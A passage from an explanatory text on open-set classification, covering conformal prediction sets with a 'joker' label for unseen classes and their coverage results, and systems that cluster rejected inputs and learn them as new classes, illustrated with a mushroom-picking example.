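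Xie and colleagues add a *joker* to the possible labels, a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. A set such as {chanterelle, joker} means that the mushroom is either a chanterelle or something missing from the table. Putting the joker in every set would be safe but uninformative, so the method tests whether it can leave the joker out. Let M₁ be the number of labels that occur exactly once. The basic test computes

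(M₁ + 1) / (n + 1),

which is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass with 1 added above and below the line. If the result is no larger than a chosen part of α, the joker can go. For 999 mushrooms with 29 species that occur once, it is 30/1,000, or 3%. A picker who allows a 10% error in total could spend 3 points on this test and leave out the joker every time.

A better version uses the features of the mushroom at hand. It measures how closely the mushroom resembles the species that occur at least twice, and counts only those of the 29 single specimens that resemble them at least as closely. If there are four, the result is 5/1,000. The joker can therefore be dropped for an ordinary-looking mushroom using less of the permitted error, while an odd-looking one keeps it. If a second test finds strong evidence that the label is new, the set contains only the joker. The permitted error α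 covers both tests and the ordinary conformal step, so the set contains the correct label, or the joker in its place, with probability at least 1 − α.

In simulations with 2,000 objects, the joker method met its 90% coverage target for every θ up to 1,000. At θ = 1,000, a third of new objects have unseen labels, so ordinary conformal sets cannot cover more than 67%. Xie and colleagues also tested the methods on photographs of celebrities, with the person's identity as the label. They drew 2,000 identities and used samples of 2,000 to 6,000 labelled photographs. The joker method reached its 80% target at every sample size. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short on the smaller samples, where many of the test photographs showed people who were not in the sample.

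Only experiments support some of this success. The researchers used the data to choose how to divide α among the three steps. The proof does not allow for this, but coverage held up in their tests. The guarantee also holds only on average over all objects, so it may fail for some labels, especially rare ones.

Above all, the guarantee requires exchangeable data. The unseen celebrities came from the same collection as the others, so the people photographed only once were a fair guide to those not yet photographed. A hospital's table provides no such guide to a lung disease that did not exist when the hospital compiled it. The number of diseases recorded once in 2018 could not be used to predict the arrival of COVID-19, so a classifier that drops the joker on that basis has no guarantee.

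### Turning rejected objects into classes

A system that repeatedly receives objects from the same new class should eventually learn that class. Zhu and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system rejects unknown objects, groups them, and learns each group as a new class. The last step can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network trained on new classes loses its ability to recognize the old ones. Jafarzadeh and colleagues add a step to decide which rejected objects are worth keeping and whether a group is good enough to become a class.

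*OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) describes a system that detects and learns new classes of short texts, such as requests to a chatbot. It replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each known class and rejects a text when every output is "no". A clustering program groups the rejected texts, and another program names each group by its keywords. When the network learns the new classes, it also trains on stored examples of the old ones, with a penalty for departing from its earlier outputs. Over four rounds, the best average accuracy was 82.5% and the lowest accuracy was 65.9%.

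Errors can build up in this cycle, since a known object that the system wrongly rejects may end up in a "new" class, and an unknown one that it accepts never reaches the clustering step. Clustering also requires an assumption about which features matter. Suppose the picker has rejected four mushrooms, two with green caps and two with blue ones, and one of each colour smells of almond. The picker can divide them into two groups equally neatly by colour or by smell. Without labels, the picker can't tell which grouping matches a difference in toxicity, and so still has to test some of them.
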